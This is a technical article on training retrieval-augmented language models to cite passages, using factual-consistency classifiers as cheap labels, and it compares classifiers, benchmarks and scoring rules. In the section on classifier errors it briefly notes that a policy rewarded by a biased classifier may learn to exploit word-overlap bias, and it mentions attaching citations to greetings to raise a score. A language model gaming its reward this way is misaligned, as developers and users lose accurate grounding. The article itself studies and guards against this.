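# Training language models to cite evidence with factual-consistency models as weak supervision

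## What the method is for, and the terms it uses

Many search engines and assistants answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation. A retrieval system finds pieces of text, called passages, that look relevant to the question. A language model then reads the question and the passages and writes an answer from them. When the answer includes citations, each sentence has a bracketed number identifying the passage that supports it, so readers can check the sentence against its source.

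A citation helps only if the cited passage supports the sentence, and often it does not. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four commercial services of the day: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Human annotators found that, on average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% at YouChat to 68.7% at perplexity.ai. Readers would have had trouble telling which answers were well supported, since the annotators rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness. YouChat got the highest rating of the four, though its citations were the least accurate.

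Those products date from early 2023, but newer models still have the problem. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families on five collections of questions. Before any special training, 2% to 40% of the sentences the models wrote in their own words lacked support in the passages.

Developers use a factual-consistency model to try to lower that figure by automating the annotator's job. The model takes each sentence with its source and estimates whether the source supports the sentence. Developers then use these estimates to train the model that wrote the answer.

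### The task and its two typical errors

Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024) define the task in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*. The model receives a question *q* and a set of retrieved passages *P*. It writes an answer of *n* sentences, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and attaches to each sentence *s*ᵢ a set of cited passages *C*ᵢ from *P*. The answer succeeds if the information in every *s*ᵢ follows from its own *C*ᵢ. This rule excludes facts that the model remembers from its earlier training, even correct ones, because a reader could not check them against the passages.

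It is also a slight oversimplification, as Aly and colleagues concede, because assistants write many sentences that state no facts, such as "Of course I can help!" Liu and colleagues exempted remarks about the system itself and questions to the user, but very little else. They thought even a statement as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic" should have a source.

An example from Aly and colleagues shows what goes wrong. The question is who has the most goals in world football. According to passage [1], FIFA recognises Pelé's 1,281 goals as the highest total by a professional, although a statistics foundation counts only 767 of them as official and puts him third, after Josef Bican (805) and Romário (772). Passage [2] is about Gerd Müller's record of 85 goals in a single year. Llama-2-Chat-70B, an open model from 2023, answered, citing [1], that Lionel Messi holds the record with 1,281 goals.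 It then added, citing [2], that some sources recognise only 767 goals and place Messi third after Bican and Romário.

The first sentence cites the right source but names the wrong man: the source gives the number 1,281 next to Pelé's name. The claim is therefore unsupported, and the error is easy to miss because nearly everything else in the sentence matches the source.

The second sentence has the same fault, naming Messi where the source names Pelé, and it also cites the wrong passage. Its figures come from passage [1], but it cites [2], a text about Gerd Müller that contains none of them. Both faults need correcting, because moving the citation to [1] would still leave the wrong name, and a sentence with only the name corrected would report passage [1] accurately but cite a passage that doesn't support it.

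That last version, with the right name but the wrong bracket, would fail one common standard and pass another. Aly and colleagues test a sentence against the passages it cites. Pham and colleagues ignore the brackets and test it against all the passages the model received. This second standard measures grounding, the degree to which the supplied passages support an answer's claims. A well-grounded answer can still cite the wrong passages, so work specifically on citations also reports citation recall, the share of sentences that their cited passages together support, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute to that support.

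### Why a classifier supplies the labels

To train a model to avoid these errors, a developer needs many answers with each sentence labeled as supported or unsupported. These labels are scarce because somebody has to read every source behind every claim. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, one response with citations took an annotator about four minutes and cost $1.00, and most responses had only one annotator. More careful labeling costs more. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, assigned five annotators to each example from a team of nine full-time staff, who had first rated 50 to 100 items in a pilot round and written a reason for every rating.

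Earlier work used human feedback to train models to give cited answers. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected 21,548 human comparisons between pairs of answers with references. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a system called GopherCite partly on 33,242 rated pairs.

At roughly ten minutes per comparison, labeling the WebGPT set alone took about 3,600 hours. Two labelers who saw the same pair agreed only 73% of the time, so the labels were still quite noisy.

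A developer also can't always buy the labels once and reuse them, because the model writes new, unlabeled answers after it has changed. Pham and colleagues sample eight answers to each training question. For a thousand questions, that is 8,000 answers, which would take more than 500 hours to read at the pace of Liu's annotators. Existing data does little to reduce the need for new labels. Aly and colleagues had four training examples with reference citations from ALCE, the citation benchmark on which they tested their method, and 335 from Hagrid, a second collection whose answers were written by GPT-4.

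Weak supervision means training on labels from a cheap, fallible automatic source instead of human annotators. Here the source is a classifier. Aly and colleagues used one with 355 million parameters to train models with seven billion, and their whole procedure ran in under fourteen hours on a single graphics processor. A developer can use such a classifier to label every answer a model produces, including those it has just produced.

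The drawback of using a classifier is that it makes mistakes. The mistake that matters most in training is the false positive, an unsupported claim that the classifier accepts as supported. Suppose a classifier accepts the first Messi sentence because the number and nearly all the wording agree with passage [1]. The sentence then enters the training data as an example of good citation, and trains the model to put the wrong name beside a figure taken from the passage. Annotators make mistakes too, as the 73% suggests, but their mistakes vary from person to person. A single classifier is likely to repeat its mistake wherever the same pattern appears, which gives the model a consistent error to learn.

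### Natural-language inference and factual consistency

These classifiers grew out of natural-language inference (NLI), an older task in language research. An NLI system takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, passage [1], used as a premise, entails the hypothesis that FIFA recognises Pelé's total as the highest by a professional footballer, and contradicts the hypothesis that Pelé comes first in the statistics foundation's count. It leaves open whether Pelé scored more often with his right foot than with his left.

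A factual-consistency model takes a source text and a claim and returns the probability that the source supports the claim. For a sentence *s* and source text *C*, write this probability as *g*(*s*, *C*), a number between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold κ, and the label follows:

*s* counts as supported by *C* if *g*(*s*, *C*) ≥ κ, and as unsupported otherwise.

If the threshold κ is 0.5, for example, a sentence that scores 0.92 passes and one that scores 0.31 fails. Some factual-consistency models return only a yes or no instead of a probability, often because their developers adapted them from natural language inference (NLI) systems.

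The two tasks are similar enough that people use their names loosely, but they differ in ways that affect training. The first difference is the number of verdicts. A factual-consistency model merges "contradicts" and "leaves open" into a single verdict of unsupported. This is reasonable for judging citations, because in either case a reader who checks the cited source for the claim about Pelé's right foot finds no support for it, and the citation has failed. But the merger loses information, because a claim that the source contradicts is usually a worse mistake than one it never mentions, and both get the same label.

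Factual consistency also differs from NLI in scope. Aly and colleagues describe it as covering all the factual information in a claim but not subjective or opinionated statements, whereas in NLI a premise can entail an opinion. Because all the factual information has to be consistent, the first Messi sentence fails because of one name, even though its total is right.

### Supported is not the same as true

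A claim is supported if it follows from the given passages, whether or not the passages are true. Rashkin and colleagues turned this into a test for annotators, who put "According to *P*" in front of the sentence, where *P* is the source, and ask whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result.

The test allows some inference. In their example, a passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes, though the number 25 appears in the passage only as a day of the month. Cases that depend on background knowledge are harder to judge. A reader can work out that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes from the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, but only if the reader already knows which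 films make up the trilogy. There is no fixed limit on how much background knowledge the reader may supply, and their definition leaves the required level of confidence to whoever runs the test. The labelers for WebGPT followed a looser rule that counted common knowledge as supported without any reference.

A statement can be true without being supported by the passage it cites, or supported by the passage but false. "Pelé played for Brazil" is true, but passage [1], as far as Aly and colleagues print it, does not support it. Supported but false statements are more worrying. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported by the quotation, which was correct in a sense, even though the answer is false.

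Menick and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale with TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to attract popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to be both supported and plausible. When raters saw the answers without the quotations, but with sample correct and incorrect answers beside them, they judged only 22.2% to be both truthful and informative. The gap appeared even though the instructions for the first judgment said that an answer known to be false could not count as supported. Menick and colleagues argue that requiring evidence is part of the problem. Few pages say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model has little to quote for the true answer, but it can quote the company's slogan for the false one.

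Readers want truth, but the method trains for support, mainly because an annotator or a classifier can judge support from the two texts alone. Judging truth requires outside research, which Nakano and colleagues decided not to ask of their labelers because it would have been difficult and subjective. Passage [1], for example, gives two counts of Pelé's goals, 1,281 and 767, from two bodies that disagree about what to count. An answer that attributes each figure to the right body is fully supported, and a classifier can confirm this without settling which body is right. The reader can trace the claim to its source but still has to decide whether to trust that source.

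### Three uses for the labels

A developer can use the classifier's verdicts in three ways. In filtering, the model writes many candidate answers, the developer keeps those whose citations the classifier accepts, and the model then trains on these answers as if people had written them (supervised fine-tuning). In ranking, the classifier scores two answers to the same question, and training makes the better-supported answer more likely and the other less likely. In reinforcement learning, the language model (now called the policy) writes answers during training and receives the classifier's score as a reward, so whatever raised the score becomes more common in its later answers.

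## Choosing a factual-consistency model

In all three uses, the trained model learns the classifier's mistakes along with its correct verdicts, and training with better classifiers has mostly produced better models. In 2020, developers could choose from a few small research models. By late 2026, they can also buy verdicts from companies that sell models for yes-or-no questions, or ask a general language model.

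### How the classifiers are built

Factual-consistency models are useful because labeled claims are scarce, but training one also requires labeled claims. FactCC, a classifier from 2020, was therefore trained on claims generated by rules. A program produced supported claims by taking sentences from news articles and either keeping them unchanged or paraphrasing them by translating them into another language and back. To produce unsupported claims, it swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added a negation. BERT, a language model with roughly 110 million parameters, was then trained on about a million of these examples to label a claim as consistent or inconsistent. The swap of Messi for Pelé is the kind of error these rules produce. But the rules produce only the errors their author thought of, and a language model that writes from sources also makes others, such as joining two facts that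 don't belong together.

In TRUE, a 2022 study comparing consistency measures, Honovich and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on about 1.7 million human-labeled pairs from existing NLI and fact-checking datasets. The model outputs 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The ALCE benchmark scores citations with this classifier, so many published results depend on it.

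AlignScore (2023) is much smaller, with 355 million parameters, but was trained on 4.7 million examples from 15 datasets, including question answering and paraphrase as well as NLI. It returns a probability, which Aly and colleagues found useful because it let them control how strict the classifier was.

Two other projects from 2023 started from summaries written by language models, so their training data contained real model errors. TrueTeacher used a 540-billion-parameter model to label about 1.4 million summaries, then trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on those labels. WeCheck collected verdicts from several weaker measures, estimated how far to trust each, and merged them into one probability per claim. It then trained a 435-million-parameter model on those probabilities.

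Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, thought the existing data was too easy, because a generated sentence often contains several facts and the evidence for each may lie in different places. They had GPT-4 write harder examples, in these steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into its separate facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support it only when read together.
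3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one of the sentences left out. If a check by GPT-4 confirms that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, the new document becomes an unsupporting source for the same claim.

For the earlier claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album came out, one sentence would give his date of birth and the other the release date, and if either were missing, the claim would be unsupported. The training data therefore includes the same claim with both labels, so the classifier can't predict the label from the claim's wording alone. A second procedure starts from human-written documents, has GPT-4 summarize parts of them, and removes one sentence at a time from the source.

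The two procedures produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI collection that people wrote to fool earlier models. They used these 35,000 examples, less than 1% of the number used to train AlignScore, to train a version of Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters. Bespoke Labs then applied the recipe to a model with seven billion parameters, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Llama 3.1 405B, a larger open model, wrote the synthetic data for it, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Pham and colleagues used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B as the classifier for their reward.

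Some newer classifiers write out their reasoning before the verdict. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 86,024 claims, half supported and half not. They used other models to filter the examples, then trained a four-billion-parameter model to reason, decide and justify its answer. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) did something similar with a one-billion-parameter model. When they trained the same model to give the verdict alone, its balanced accuracy (where guessing scores 50) fell from 78.1 to 57.5.

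The newest kind is the decision model, which several companies began selling in 2026. It takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns one answer with a probability, but writes no text. A developer can also prompt a general language model, with no special training, to judge whether a source supports a claim.

Many of these classifiers were themselves trained on automatic labels. A developer who trains with MiniCheck uses weak supervision twice, because GPT-4's outputs helped train the classifier and the classifier's outputs train the policy. GPT-4's mistakes can therefore reach the policy. When Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the reasoning for their training data, it disagreed with the human label on about 21% of 30,400 claims, which gives a rough idea of how common such mistakes might be. They discarded those claims, which probably removed some wrong human labels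 but also some of the hardest cases.

### How they score against human labels

The usual test is LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. It now includes eleven datasets and 29,320 test claims, each with a source document and a human label. One of the datasets, ClaimVerify, comes from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines.

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

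balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. In one sample of 45 claims from RAGTruth, one of the benchmark's datasets, 41 were supported, so a classifier that accepted every claim would be right 91% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. The benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on its datasets.

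The table lists the older classifiers. The scores for T5, AlignScore and the smaller MiniCheck are from 2024, when the benchmark had ten datasets. A dash marks classifiers that Tang and colleagues did not test.

| Classifier | Parameters | Source of training labels | Output | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC (2020) | 110 million | rules that alter sentences | label | – |
| TRUE's T5 (2022) | 11 billion | people | 1 or 0 | 61.0 |
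| AlignScore (2023) | 355 million | 15 existing datasets | probability | 70.4 |
| TrueTeacher (2023) | 11 billion | a 540-billion-parameter model | label | – |
| WeCheck (2023) | 435 million | merged verdicts of weaker measures | probability | – |
| MiniCheck-Flan-T5 (2024) | 770 million | GPT-4, and people for ANLI | probability | 74.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (2024) | 7 billion | Llama 3.1 405B, and people for ANLI | probability | 77.4 |

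Decision models have since overtaken all of these. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the leaderboard as they read it on 9 November 2026 and checked it again on the 15th. Bespoke Labs' Nimble-v4-max led with 79.45, followed by Cloudflare's Clef (79.0), Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev (78.7 each), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5). Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, combines three models from different providers and scored 79.51.

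These differences are too small to guide the choice of model. Hobbs and Hinson give a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53 for GauntletScore, which includes the scores of all five models below it. Its lead also depends on one dataset of news summaries, AggreFact-CNN. Without that dataset, GauntletScore would average 79.8 over the other ten, below Nimble-v4-max at 80.6. Rao and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model scored 78.1, but they trained it on the benchmark's development split, which contains claims from the same datasets as the test split, whereas MiniCheck was trained without any claims from those datasets.

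The best score has risen only about two points since Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B came out in 2024, perhaps partly because some of the human labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 1,749 claims from the LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others. They found 117 with the wrong label and 159 too ambiguous to label. When they corrected or removed these, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth among nine models. The best model overall was OpenAI's reasoning model o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt. It scored 88.7 on macro F1, which also gives both labels equal weight, against 81.2 for MiniCheck.

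Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% figure to the full datasets, because they filtered and balanced the sample first. Their method may also slightly favor large language models, since people reviewed only claims where at least one such model disagreed with the original label. Still, a developer who reads only the leaderboard would probably underrate a well-prompted large model.

The average also hides which mistakes a classifier makes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims. Their balanced accuracies were 73.3 and 73.8, a difference well within chance. But Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23.2%), while Astra accepted 28 (14.1%). These are false positives, so the difference is large for training.

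Scores vary much more across the component datasets than across the top models. Nimble-v4-max scores 90.5 on RAGTruth and 75.9 on ClaimVerify, but 60.4 on ExpertQA, where specialists wrote the questions. The top six models all score about 60 on ExpertQA, not far above guessing.

### The errors they are known to make

**Word overlap.** Some classifiers accept a claim because it shares words with the source. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed in 2019 that NLI models given "The doctor was paid by the actor" tended to accept "The doctor paid the actor", which has the same words with the roles reversed. Newer classifiers can have the same problem. When Rao and colleagues trained a version of their classifier by reinforcement learning, it drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's phrasing, and it scored lower than the version without this training (74.2 against 78.1). A policy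 rewarded with such a classifier's score may learn to exploit this bias.

**Background knowledge.** A classifier also uses facts it learned in earlier training. In an example from Seo and colleagues, the source is a news article about "United" and the claim calls the club the "Red Devils". A model trained on text that gives this as Manchester United's nickname accepts the claim, but the annotator, perhaps unaware of the nickname, had marked the claim as unsupported. The model's answer is reasonable here, but using background knowledge does more damage when the model supplies a figure that the passage never gives.

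**Numbers and dates.** If a source says that a bakery sold 40 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday, it supports the claim that the bakery sold 60 in total but not the claim that it sold 80. Matching words can't distinguish the two claims. Rao and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into 2,634 source-claim pairs of this kind, half of them supported. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 51.3% right and their own model 52.2%, both close to chance. Adding 398 arithmetic examples and 614 scientific ones to the training data raised their model's accuracy to 61.0%. Dates need the same care, since a claim can be wrong only in the order of events. Rounding causes a milder problem, since even people disagree about whether a source that says 1000.3 supports a claim that says 1000.

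Checking a claim can require evidence from several sentences. Tang and colleagues give the example of a broadcast about flight delays. One speaker reports that airlines blame weather and labor problems, which they say are beyond their control. An expert answers that he understands about the weather but that labor is the airlines' own responsibility. A generated summary says that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To reject it, a classifier has to combine the two speakers' remarks and recognize that the expert disagrees only about labor.

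Small classifiers are weakest on claims that need complex reasoning. When Seo and colleagues tested models on CoverBench, a dataset of such claims, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Better training data closes part of the gap. They raised one model's score from 58.5 to 66.0 by adding 25,200 synthetic training examples whose evidence came from several documents.

**Long sources.** A classifier that reads a long source in pieces may never see all the evidence for a claim at once. For example, a report might name a minister in its first paragraph and refer to her only as "she" twenty paragraphs later, in the sentence that supports the claim. AggreFact-CNN, which pairs full-length articles with summaries of several sentences, is among the hardest datasets for the leading models, which score between 63.9 and 67.8 on it. Hobbs and Hinson reached 76.45 by splitting each claim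 into parts and checking each part with more than one model. Wrong labels explain some of the difficulty. In the sample that Seo and colleagues checked, correcting the labels reduced the number of AggreFact-CNN claims marked unsupported from 47 to 21.

**Specialist domains.** *PremiseCheck* (2026) tests a system that uses a classifier to check assertions in peer reviews of language-technology papers against the papers themselves. On a measure where guessing gives 50, the system scored 63.0 with Jev as the classifier and 54.0 with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. MiniCheck was too strict in this setting. It assigned a probability of support below 0.3 to 25.5% of the assertions that did not allege an omission, compared with 11.2% for Jev.

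For science in general, the evidence conflicts. On SciFact, a set of claims about research findings, Rao and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 50.0 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, but Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 89.8 on a smaller, corrected sample. The difference in measures can't account for a gap that wide. One of Rao's own models scored 21.7 on the same data, far worse than guessing, which suggests that something was wrong with the test's set-up. I would give Rao's SciFact figures little weight.

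### What to choose by

A developer should first measure how often the classifier's verdicts match human judgments on sentences from the model in training. A published score is no substitute, as *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) shows. The study's automatic scorer was fairly stable, changing 10% to 14% of its verdicts when run again, but it matched human judgments on only half the claims. The largest cause of disagreement was a fault in the text given to the scorer, which no benchmark could have revealed.

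The sample has to contain enough unsupported sentences to measure the false-positive rate. With 100 unsupported sentences and a false-positive rate of 20%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. If a fifth of the language model's sentences are unsupported, finding 100 unsupported ones requires labeling about 500.

It also helps to look separately at how many flags are wrong and how many unsupported claims pass. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test on 6,921 claims, of which people had marked 1,206 as unsupported. The classifier flagged 2,584 claims, and 60% of those flags were wrong. That would be a poor result for deleting errors from finished answers, but it looks much better for filtering training data. Only 171 of the 4,337 claims that passed were unsupported, or about 4%, down from 17% before the filter. The filter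 also removed 1,549 supported claims.

Cost matters because training needs so many checks. The 8,000 answers in the earlier example, at four sentences each, need 32,000 checks for one pass through the questions. At the prices in Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, that pass would cost about $1.50 with Jev and about $286 with GPT-6 Astra. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would take roughly an hour on the developer's own hardware, based on the rate of 500 documents a minute given in Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck 7B*. Other comparisons show gaps of the same order. *FaithLens* (2025), for example, lists a cost of $0.1 for its own eight-billion-parameter classifier and $15.3 for GPT-5.2.

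Do Rosario and Atef also tried running Jev on every claim and using Astra only where Jev's confidence was low. This cost two-thirds less than using Astra alone, with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy. But the combination still accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, and sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well.

A developer who wants to set a strict threshold or give a graded reward needs a model that outputs a probability. AlignScore, MiniCheck and the decision models do, but OpenAI's interface doesn't return one for GPT-6 Astra. Asking a model to state its confidence in words produces a different and less dependable quantity. Even a real probability may be less informative than it looks. Tang and colleagues note that most classifiers give scores close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the threshold has little effect, and Jev's confidence was no better than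 chance for identifying which claims needed a second opinion.

For specialist text, the developer should draw the sample of 500 from that specialty and expect the ranking to change. If most errors are of one kind, a small addition may be enough. Hobbs and Hinson, for example, use a separate rule to compare the numbers in a claim with those in its source.

The developer also needs a second classifier for evaluation, because the one used in training would miss the errors that the language model learned from it. Aly and colleagues scored their citations with TRUE's T5, which is independent of AlignScore but rather weak, with a score of 61.0. Pham and colleagues trained with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and evaluated with Gemma-4-31B, MiniCheck-Flan-T5 and AlignScore.

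Factual-consistency models with different names may not be independent. MiniCheck-Flan-T5 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B come from the same recipe, and another version of MiniCheck is AlignScore with further training. Of Pham's three models, Gemma is the safest choice for independence because it is a general language model from a different family. For most projects, it is practical to train with a small classifier that returns a probability and reserve a large model from another family for evaluation.

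## Turning an answer into support labels

A factual-consistency model judges one claim against one source text, but a generated answer has several sentences, each with its own citations, and some of them make sense only after the ones before. A developer has to break the answer into pairs of source and claim, then turn the classifier's scores into labels for training. The usual order is:

1. Split the answer into sentences or smaller claims. Remove the bracketed numbers from the text, but record which passages each sentence cites.
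2. Rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, replacing words like "he" with the names they stand for.
3. Join the passages that the sentence cites into one source text, the premise.
4. Give the premise and the sentence to the classifier, which returns the score *g*(*s*, *C*).
5. Label the sentence as supported if the score reaches the threshold κ.
6. Combine the sentence labels into a verdict or a score for the whole answer.

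Each step involves a choice that affects which mistakes end up in the training data.

### Sentences or smaller claims

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, the paper that introduced ALCE, split answers at sentence boundaries. So do Aly and colleagues and Pham and colleagues. This option takes the least compute, with one check per sentence, but a sentence containing several facts gets only one label. In an example from *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024), a sentence describes Macquarie Island as the most humid place in Australia and adds that it lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page supports the humidity but not the location. Labeling the whole sentence "unsupported" is correct, but doesn't show which claim lacks support.

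Splitting a sentence into atomic claims, each with a single fact, lets a developer check which parts are supported. *ALiiCE* (2024), an evaluation method, splits sentences using dependency trees, which diagram the grammatical links between words. A developer can also ask a language model to list the claims, though the list will contain some mistakes. For a different measure, Gao and colleagues had a model write short claims from reference answers. They checked 120 of these by hand and found 8 that were unfaithful or irrelevant.

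Splitting also changes the error rates, because a sentence usually counts as supported only if all its claims pass. Suppose the classifier accepts 85% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. A sentence with three supported claims passes only 61% of the time (0.85³), and a sentence with two supported claims and one unsupported claim passes 14% of the time (0.85² × 0.20). If the classifier judged whole sentences with the same error rates, these sentences would pass 85% and 20% of the time. So splitting works rather like a stricter threshold: it removes some false positives but also rejects many supported sentences. It probably rejects fewer of them in practice than this example suggests, because a short claim is easier to judge than a long sentence.

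### Pronouns

Suppose an answer names Messi as the record holder and continues, "He scored 1,281 goals [1]." Passage [1] attributes that total to Pelé. A classifier given only the second sentence of the answer to check against the passage can match "he" to Pelé and label the sentence as supported, even though "he" refers to Messi in the answer.

To prevent this, a developer can have a language model replace the pronoun before scoring. The developer should give this model the question and the answer but not the passages. If it also had passage [1], it might write "Pelé" and correct the mistake. The model can also choose the wrong name, and the classifier then checks a claim that isn't in the answer. The rewritten sentence is used only for scoring, and the training data keeps the original.

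Another option is to give the classifier the question and the full answer as context. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 as the judge on seven collections of human-labeled claims. The extra text didn't improve GPT-3.5's average score and sometimes lowered it. The paper didn't test pronouns separately, but the result favors rewriting.

### Sentences that need no citation

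In ALCE, a sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. Gao and colleagues thought this was reasonable because almost every sentence in their models' answers stated something that needed a source. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used the same rule in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* when they compared 45 systems for TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology.

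The rule is less suitable for a chat assistant. If a three-sentence answer opens with "Of course I can help!", it can't score above two-thirds. Training on that score may teach the model to drop the greeting, which is harmless, or, worse, to attach a citation to it. A developer can exempt sentences that state no facts, but this requires another classifier to find them, and any factual claim it misclassifies as small talk goes unchecked. Aly and colleagues suggest adding a label for sentences that go beyond the sources, but they didn't test it.

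Some sentences state a fact but add almost no information. Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the classifier accepts it from the question alone, as it would "The song was released" for a question about a song. Before any training, 21.5% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B, one of their models, wrote in answer to ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, were vacuous. The passages may well support such a sentence, but the label doesn't show whether the model can use evidence. The test requires one more check per sentence. It won't reliably catch greetings, since a question doesn't support "Of course I can help!" either.

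### One premise or several

Joining the cited passages lets the classifier combine evidence from them. It needs to do this to check the claim about George Harrison's age if his date of birth and the album's release date are in different passages.

A joined premise may be too long for the classifier. Many older models process at most 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words, and discard the rest. ALCE usually stays within this limit because its passages have 100 words and a sentence can cite at most three of them. But *ALiiCE* describes an ASQA answer whose joined passages were too long. Whole web pages can far exceed this limit. Zhang and colleagues cut pages of several thousand words into chunks of at most 150 words.

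Scoring each passage separately avoids the problem. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in the *EvidenceRL* reward because they found that joined evidence exceeded the classifier's input limit and diluted the signal. Thakur and colleagues also had the impression that their judge, GPT-4o, did better with one passage at a time.

A developer who scores the passages separately typically keeps the highest score. The Harrison sentence would then fail, since neither passage supports it alone. False positives also become more likely, because the classifier has a chance to make an error on each passage. If it accepts an unsupported claim 20% of the time and its errors are independent, a sentence with three citations that don't support it passes 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). It is usually better to join the passages when they fit in the classifier's input and score them separately only when they don't.

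### Partial support

A yes-or-no classifier has no suitable label for a passage that supports only part of a sentence, as in the Macquarie Island example. In the audit of search engines by Liu and colleagues, annotators judged 12,681 statement-citation pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted 6,616 of these with full support, 1,445 (11%) with partial support and 4,620 with none. Partial support was more common at TREC, where annotators who worked without seeing a model's labels assigned it to 1,652 of 6,742 pairs (25%).

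Thakur and colleagues gave full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Partial support is the least reliable of these labels. GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed mostly over it, and Zhang and colleagues found that even the best automatic measures did not identify it reliably. Gao and colleagues got poor results when they asked ChatGPT to identify it.

The definition of the label also matters. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the judge's instructions define "fully supported" as having most of the information supported by the source. The Macquarie Island sentence and the one that gives Pelé's total to Messi might both pass under that definition. For training, it is safest to count partial support as unsupported, because a partly supported sentence contains at least one claim that its source doesn't back, although the developer then loses some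 mostly good sentences.

### Citation recall, precision and F1

Gao and colleagues combine the labels, which are 1 or 0 with TRUE's T5, into two scores.

The recall of a sentence *s*ᵢ is 1 if it has at least one citation and the classifier accepts it from all its cited passages *C*ᵢ joined together. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's citation recall is the average over its *n* sentences:

citation recall = (recall of *s*₁ + … + recall of *s*ₙ) / *n*

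Precision concerns individual citations. A citation *c* of sentence *s*ᵢ is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- *c* alone does not support *s*ᵢ, and
- the other passages in *C*ᵢ still support *s*ᵢ when *c* is left out.

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0.

citation precision = (sum of the citations' scores) / (number of citations in the answer)

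Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives as:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, an answer might have three sentences. Sentence 1 cites [1] and [2], but only [1] supports it on its own. Sentence 2 cites [3], which doesn't support it. Sentence 3 cites [1] and [4], which support it only together.

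| Sentence | Citation | Supports the sentence alone? | Do the others suffice without it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1] | yes | no | 1 |
| 1 | [2] | no | yes | 0 |
| 2 | [3] | no | there are no others | 0 |
| 3 | [1] | no | no | 1 |
| 3 | [4] | no | no | 1 |

Sentences 1 and 3 have a recall of 1, so citation recall is 2/3. Three of the five citations score 1, so citation precision is 3/5. F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.667 / (0.6 + 0.667), or about 0.63.

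Citation [3] scores 0 only because its sentence has a recall of 0. It isn't irrelevant under the two conditions, because nothing else cited supports the sentence. The precision formula in Aly and colleagues' filter omits the recall requirement, so [3] would score 1 and the answer's precision would be 0.83 instead of 0.6. This does little harm in their filter, which also requires high recall, but precision figures from different papers may not be comparable.

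If two passages each support a sentence alone, both score 1, so the rule does not require the smallest possible set of citations. Gao and colleagues chose this because people often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

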